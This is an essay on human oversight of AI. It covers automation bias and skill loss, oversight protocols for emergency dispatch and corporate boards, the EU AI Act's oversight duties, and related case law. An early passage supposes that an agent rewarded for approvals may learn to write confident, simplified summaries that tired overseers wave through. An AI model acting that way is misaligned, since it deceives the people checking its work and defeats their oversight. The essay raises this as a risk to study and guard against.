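People who rely on a system for years may lose the ability to judge it, because they no longer do the routine work that kept them competent. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, since the operator must still step in when the machine fails.

There is some evidence that AI tools can erode human abilities. According to Scientific American, a 2025 study of experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for disease inside the body with a flexible camera, shows how quickly this can happen. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed to the decline.

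Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make over-reliance worse. An agent takes many steps, faster than a person can follow, and repeatedly asks for permission. The person must judge each step and foresee its consequences while working towards their own goal. Many people get tired of the requests and stop reading them. They also lose the chance to learn what a mistake looks like, because the agent does the work that would have taught them. If the developer counts approvals as success in training, the agent may learn to write confident, simple summaries that tired people approve.

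This is a position paper, and some steps in its argument have better evidence than others. Research on automation has long supported the claim that attention fades. Evidence that overseeing agents erodes skill comes mostly from related activities, such as writing essays with chatbots, and from users' own accounts. The paper presents the training loop as a possibility but does not demonstrate it.

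One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act. This difference explains why agents are harder to oversee, but it doesn't show whether overseers' skills keep declining. Researchers would have to test the same overseers without AI over months or years to find out.

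They propose regular practice without AI as a remedy. In the 1,000-case example, staff were right 81% of the time alone and 92% with the system, so handling one live case in 20 unaided would cause five or six extra errors. Practice on completed or simulated cases would avoid these errors and take only time. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, distinguish auditing an agent's work afterwards from monitoring and steering it as it runs. Auditing is the easiest to combine with practice, because an auditor can redo a task before looking at what the agent did.

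### What each design can look like

| Design | Seconds: an emergency call | Hours: a long fire or flood | Weeks: an acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | One key press, but never before an alert to send more help | One sentence and a probability | A written estimate from each director |
| Explanation | The caller's words that set off the alert | The forecast's assumptions beside current measurements | The exact passage behind each claim |
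| Confidence | Uncertain cases go to a person | A range, with the system's past errors | A range, with the system's past errors |
| Reasons | Afterwards, for a random sample | One sentence per major decision | A paragraph from each director |
| Second review | Only before sending less help | A colleague who has not seen the advice | An analyst outside the deal team |
| Structured challenge | Impractical | Ten minutes on the plan's assumptions | A full meeting |
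| Training with failures | Simulated calls | Command exercises | Past deals with planted errors |

The two protocols below combine these designs. Neither has been trialled as a whole, so an organisation should first test them on past cases.

### A protocol for a dispatch room

In a control room, software might extract addresses, warn of cardiac arrests, recommend ambulances and suggest transferring some callers to a nurse line. Under the override rule, staff would need only modest evidence to send more help but strong evidence to send less. They would therefore do most of their checking on the suggested transfers.

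| Who | Checks what | Against which source | What the system logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-taker | The extracted address | The caller, who repeats it, and the phone's location | Extracted and confirmed addresses |
| Call-taker | A cardiac arrest alert, as soon as it appears | The caller's answer about the patient's breathing | Time of the alert, the answer and the action |
| Call-taker, before the software shows any transfer suggestion | Whether the patient can safely wait | The caller's answers to the scripted questions | First choice, suggestion and final choice |
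| A nurse who has not seen the suggestion | Every proposed transfer | The caller, directly | The nurse's decision and reason |
| Dispatcher | A recommended ambulance that isn't the nearest | The displayed reason, and the crew by radio | Vehicle recommended, vehicle sent and reason |
| Supervisor, every week | A random sample of calls, including some without alerts | Ambulance, hospital and nurse-line records | Wrong advice followed and right advice rejected |

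Suppose a woman calls because her father feels sick and his jaw hurts, which can be a sign of a heart attack. The call-taker is unsure and records that the call can wait. The software has transcribed "jaw" as "throat", so it suggests transferring the call to a nurse, and the call-taker agrees. The nurse asks the daughter what is wrong, hears about the jaw and sends an ambulance. The supervisor can then search the log for other calls with the same transcription error.

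If there are 40 proposed transfers a day and each check takes 90 seconds, the nurse spends an hour a day checking. When no nurse is free, the patient keeps their place in the ambulance queue.

The weekly sample has to be larger than one might expect. If none of 50 transferred patients was seriously ill, the true rate of serious illness could still be as high as about 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% requires about 300 patients, none of them seriously ill. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal, in which experts would audit random samples of medical AI's work over time. The supervisor should also have the authority to switch off transfer suggestions immediately if errors increase.

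### A protocol for a board

A board has time to have an AI-assisted analysis checked before any director reads it, and this check keeps a wrong figure from anchoring the discussion. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from approving an AI's output should oversee it, so executives who want a deal shouldn't check the analysis behind it.

| Who | Checks what | Against which source | What the company secretary logs |
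|---|---|---|---|
| Each director, before seeing the analysis | Whether the purchase is likely to succeed | A short file of accounts and contracts, without AI summaries | A probability, a reason and what would change their mind |
| The deal team | Whether the AI's answer depends on how they asked | A second, neutrally worded prompt that doesn't reveal their preference | Both prompts, both answers and the model's version |
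| An analyst outside the deal team | Every important figure, quotation and reference | Audited accounts, contracts and original documents | The source of each claim, or "not found" |
| A second analyst who has not seen the AI's recommendation | The company's value | The same original documents | The valuation and its range |
| A director with no stake in the deal | The assumptions behind the plan | Customer contracts and outside experts | Each assumption and the evidence for it |
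| All directors | Whether to follow the recommendation | Everything above | Final probability, vote and reason, for or against |

The analyst's check is the kind that would have exposed the West Ham match or Deloitte's invented references.

In the purchase example described earlier, the board should buy only if it is at least 67% sure of success. The directors' median first estimate is 60%. The AI's draft recommends buying and puts the target's annual sales growth at 12%. The analyst traces that figure to a press release and finds 5% in the audited accounts. After reading the corrected analysis, which still describes large cost savings, the directors raise their median estimate to 70%. In the challenge meeting, they learn that the plan assumes the target's largest customer will stay, although that customer's contract ends in eight months. The median falls to 55%, and the board declines.

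The log shows that the analysis raised the directors' confidence by 10 points and that one contract lowered it by 15. After one year and again after three, the audit committee should compare the forecasts with what happened, which will reveal bad advice that directors accepted. It should also follow the companies the board chose not to buy, because otherwise it will miss good advice that directors rejected.

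## Who is responsible, and what the law requires

No law requires dispatch rooms or boards to follow protocols like these. The European Union's 2024 AI Act comes closest, because it requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as *high-risk*. Those duties don't apply yet, and they will cover far more software in ambulance control rooms than in boardrooms. Britain and the United States rely mostly on older laws about data, equality, negligence and company directors.

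### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, the provider of a high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it to:

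- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears dangerous, report serious incidents and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, so a European city that used prompts like Seattle's would have to inform callers.

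The duty on automation bias is weak because it requires only awareness of the bias, and awareness did little to protect the students in Skitka's flight simulator. Six months is also a short time to keep logs, since a lawsuit over a delayed ambulance can begin much later.

### Which emergency systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Its entry on emergencies, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, or decide who gets help first. It also covers emergency patient triage. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples but are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

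| System | Commission's draft view |
|---|---|
| Listens to a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency and assists the call-taker | High-risk |
| Flags urgent calls waiting in a queue | High-risk |
| Forecasts a wildfire and recommends where to send crews | High-risk |
| Forecasts wildfires without any link to dispatch | Not covered |
| Transcribes calls and picks out keywords | Not covered |
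| Analyses weather risks to help position crews in advance, subject to a commander's confirmation | Covered but exempt |
| Shows an on-site commander where casualties are, without ranking them | Covered but exempt |

The first example closely matches the Copenhagen cardiac arrest alerts. Seattle's prompts would probably count too, because they sort callers by how urgently they need help.

A provider can't avoid these duties just by putting a human in the loop. It can claim an exemption if the system only does something minor, such as preparing material for a person's assessment, but the Commission says a specific recommendation about a case goes beyond preparation. This is sensible, given how often people follow recommendations. Yet the Commission exempts the tool for positioning crews partly because analysts and a commander confirm the priorities. If they almost always accept the tool's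 suggestions, those suggestions have as much influence as a recommendation.

The Commission's treatment of transcription software also leaves a gap. If the transcript feeds a program that classifies calls, the Commission would treat the software and the program as one high-risk system. But if a call-taker reads the transcript directly, the software isn't covered, even though an error such as "throat" for "jaw" could mislead her just as badly.

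### Control rooms for power, water and gas

The Act's entry on critical infrastructure covers only *safety components* in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not list oil, so it would not cover an AI assistant in a control room like Enbridge's.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, classes software that detects anomalies in an electricity grid as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns. The software is not high-risk if it detects anomalies for an operator to check, because it then merely enriches the operator's decision. This is one of the page's puzzling distinctions, because the same product could fit both descriptions.

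The Commission also excludes a system that warns grid operators of impending outages. It reasons that the warning is one precaution among several and that a false alarm doesn't cause an outage. This reasoning leaves out omission errors, since operators who rely on the warnings may miss an outage that the software fails to predict.

These examples predate a change in the law. Under the definition adopted in July 2026, a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A provider that sells outage warnings to protect hospitals might find it hard to argue that its product falls outside that definition.

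### Why most strategy tools are not high-risk

The list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, and it doesn't include acquisitions, market entry, sales forecasts or product prices. A board could buy a competitor on a chatbot's advice without triggering Article 14. The duties would apply to software used to choose which employees to dismiss after the purchase, because the list includes decisions about hiring, promotion and dismissal. It also covers assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance, but not assessing whether a company can repay a loan.

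If a provider presents a general-purpose chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. An ambulance service that turned an ordinary chatbot into a tool for ranking emergency calls could itself become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to a targeting system such as Maven.

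### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

| System | Oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| New system for a use listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
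| Older system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older system | Only after a significant change to its design |

A public ambulance service that buys dispatch software in November 2027 may therefore have until August 2030 to comply, while a private power company that buys a system that same month may never have to comply unless someone significantly changes the system's design.

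The amendments also weakened a duty on nearly all organisations that use AI, including those that use it for strategy. These organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to help staff learn about it, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Police and emergency services in Britain

Britain has no general equivalent of Article 14. Its data protection law gives people extra rights over significant decisions made solely by automated means, including the rights to demand that a human intervene and to contest the result. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines such decisions as those with "no meaningful human involvement". These extra rights therefore depend largely on whether the dispatcher or officer who approved the decision really considered it.

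In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. On that reasoning, a decision may count as automated even if a person formally approves it.

British public bodies must also consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes and people with disabilities. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition, partly because the force had not satisfied itself that the software had no racial or sex bias. Officers reviewed each match before acting, but the court did not think this met the duty, and noted that people make mistakes too. An ambulance service would similarly need to ask whether its speech recognition works for callers with strong accents, rather than assume that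 dispatchers will catch its errors.

Whether a victim can claim compensation for negligence depends on the emergency service. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the Court of Appeal held an ambulance service liable because it accepted an emergency call about an asthma attack and arrived late without a good reason. But in *Michael* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected a negligence claim against two police forces. Joanna Michael had called 999 about a violent former partner, who killed her before officers arrived. One force had given her call a lower priority than the other had. The court let a separate human rights claim continue. Neither case involved AI, but even if software had suggested the priority, a court would probably still begin by asking whether the service owed the caller a duty of care.

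### Public bodies in the United States

American rules differ between federal agencies, states and cities. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum, M-25-21, on AI use that binds federal agencies but not a city fire department or a county 911 centre. For "high-impact" uses, which include those that could seriously affect people's safety or rights, agencies must test the system before deployment, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. They must stop using a system that doesn't comply unless they obtain a waiver.

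Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. Under a 2024 settlement, officers need other evidence before they arrest someone the software has matched, even if a witness then picks that person from a photo line-up. The witness may choose the same person as the software simply because he looks like the culprit. For remote facial recognition, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, though the EU or a member state can exempt police by law if it considers the requirement disproportionate. The Detroit agreement goes further by requiring independent evidence, since two people who compare the same photographs can be misled by the same resemblance.

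Under a California law adopted in 2025, a police officer who writes a report with AI must sign it to confirm its accuracy, and the department must disclose the use of AI and keep the first AI draft.

States also differ on whether people can sue over a poor emergency response. In *Norg v. City of Seattle* (2023), Washington's Supreme Court allowed a negligence claim from a couple who said crews went to the wrong place after a 911 call about a heart attack. Many states give emergency call centres more protection from lawsuits.

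### Directors who rely on AI advice

Courts mostly judge directors by how they reached a decision rather than by its outcome. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts apply the *business judgment rule*, presuming that directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in the company's interests. A board that bought a company after careful study is therefore protected from liability even if the purchase fails. This suits decisions where good advice can lead to bad results.

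The presumption can fail if directors barely inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting. They had relied on a 20-minute oral presentation by the chief executive and had no valuation study. A board that approved a sale after reading one unchecked AI summary would be in a similar position.

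Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or outside experts. The expert must be a "person" whom the company chose with reasonable care and whom the directors reasonably believe to be competent. A chatbot is unlikely to qualify, so a director who consults one privately probably doesn't get this protection. A director who relies on a finance chief's report probably does, even if AI helped to write it, unless there were obvious reasons to doubt it.

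However, careless directors seldom pay damages. After *Van Gorkom*, Delaware allowed companies to exempt directors from damages for breaches of the duty of care, and many did. The exemption doesn't cover bad faith, which can include making no effort to monitor a central risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim to proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker whose board had no system for monitoring food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. A company whose profits depend on one pricing model, as Zillow's home-buying business did, might need board-level reports on that model's errors.

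In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, skill and diligence. They can delegate work but must supervise it, as the High Court held in *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999) after a trader's hidden losses destroyed the bank. British law has no formal business judgment rule, but judges are reluctant to second-guess honest commercial decisions.

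The Australian case *ASIC v Healey* (2011) bears most directly on AI summaries. Directors of the property group Centro approved accounts that wrongly classified more than A$1 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Management and the auditors had missed the error, but the Federal Court held that the directors should have read the accounts themselves and noticed it. The court didn't accept the volume of board papers as an excuse, because a board can control the information it receives. A director could reasonably use AI to help her navigate 800 pages of board papers, but she would still have to read the accounts she approves.

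A company can't pass the blame to its software either. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a bereaved passenger wrong information about fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they generally assumed people could catch an algorithm's mistakes. He argues that research shows people can't do this reliably. The promise of oversight makes a flawed system seem acceptable, so agencies adopt software they would otherwise have to reject. When the software fails, they can blame the person who was supposed to check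 it.

Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review this evidence before the agency could use the algorithm.

The Seattle Fire Department's defence of its prompts illustrates his concern. The department stressed that dispatchers make the final decision, but it published no figures on how often they reject bad prompts.

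The AI Act partly addresses Green's argument. It treats human oversight as protection against the risks that remain after a system has met the other requirements, including those on accuracy, and a human in the loop doesn't by itself make a system low-risk. But the Act doesn't require trial evidence that overseers catch errors.

Another possible objection to Green's view is that people sometimes catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff at an American child abuse hotline who decided which reports to investigate. A technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. They had other information about the families and the authority to act on it. The study is evidence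 against the claim that oversight is always a formality, though it doesn't show that staff caught most of the errors.

Working conditions can also change how well people oversee AI. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, payment and feedback made people less likely to follow wrong answers. The evidence on extra time is mixed, and training that consists of warnings does little. On balance, these findings support Green's demand for proof, because an agency can't tell whether its own oversight arrangements work without testing them.

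### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that blaming the nearest human protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the plane. Public attention focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them with little practice at flying manually.

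The legal aftermath of a 2018 crash in Arizona partly fits her description. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. US accident investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for failing to counter the complacency that automation tends to cause.

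Vasquez could have watched the road, so she was not only a scapegoat. But Uber had designed a job that required her to stay alert for hours while doing almost nothing. Her inattention was a predictable result, and only Uber could have changed the design.

A fair inquiry would ask whether the person had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little information and about a minute to decide. The West Midlands Police employee now under investigation for conduct had time to look up a football result, although the force had not finished planning its training on AI. It may be fair to blame the employee for the search, but that would not explain why nobody else checked the claim for almost seven weeks.

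### Which duties can be tested

An organisation can meet many oversight duties on paper by naming someone. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies asked to document human oversight under Article 26 often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Most of the duties could be tested more directly:

| Duty | Paper evidence | Measured evidence |
|---|---|---|
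| Understand the system's limits | A training certificate | Share of simulated faults that overseers notice |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A warning on the screen | Over-reliance rate when test advice is wrong |
| Be able to override | An override button | How often staff override wrong advice, and how long it takes |
| Be able to stop the system | A written procedure | Time to a safe stop in an unannounced drill |
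| Have competence and authority | A name and job title | Results of the tests above, and what happened to staff who overrode |
| Monitor and suspend | A named contact | Time from the first sign of a fault to suspension |

Keeping logs and informing people are easier to verify, because an inspector can simply ask for the logs or the notice.

Nobody has agreed on what results would be good enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer recognises automation bias. European standards bodies are supposed to turn the Act's requirements into technical standards, but by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

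A regulator could start by asking whether the system does less harm with its overseers than without them. The staff in the 1,000-case example overturned more right answers than wrong ones, so they may have done more harm than good. A regulator who inspected only their paperwork would miss this, because the staff might still have certificates, override buttons and a manager's full support.

California's law on police reports relies on an officer's signature, but it also makes such a test possible because it requires departments to keep the first AI draft. An auditor could compare a sample of drafts with the signed reports and the body-camera footage, and count how many false statements officers corrected and how many they left in the reports they signed. Those counts would show how well officers' review catches errors.
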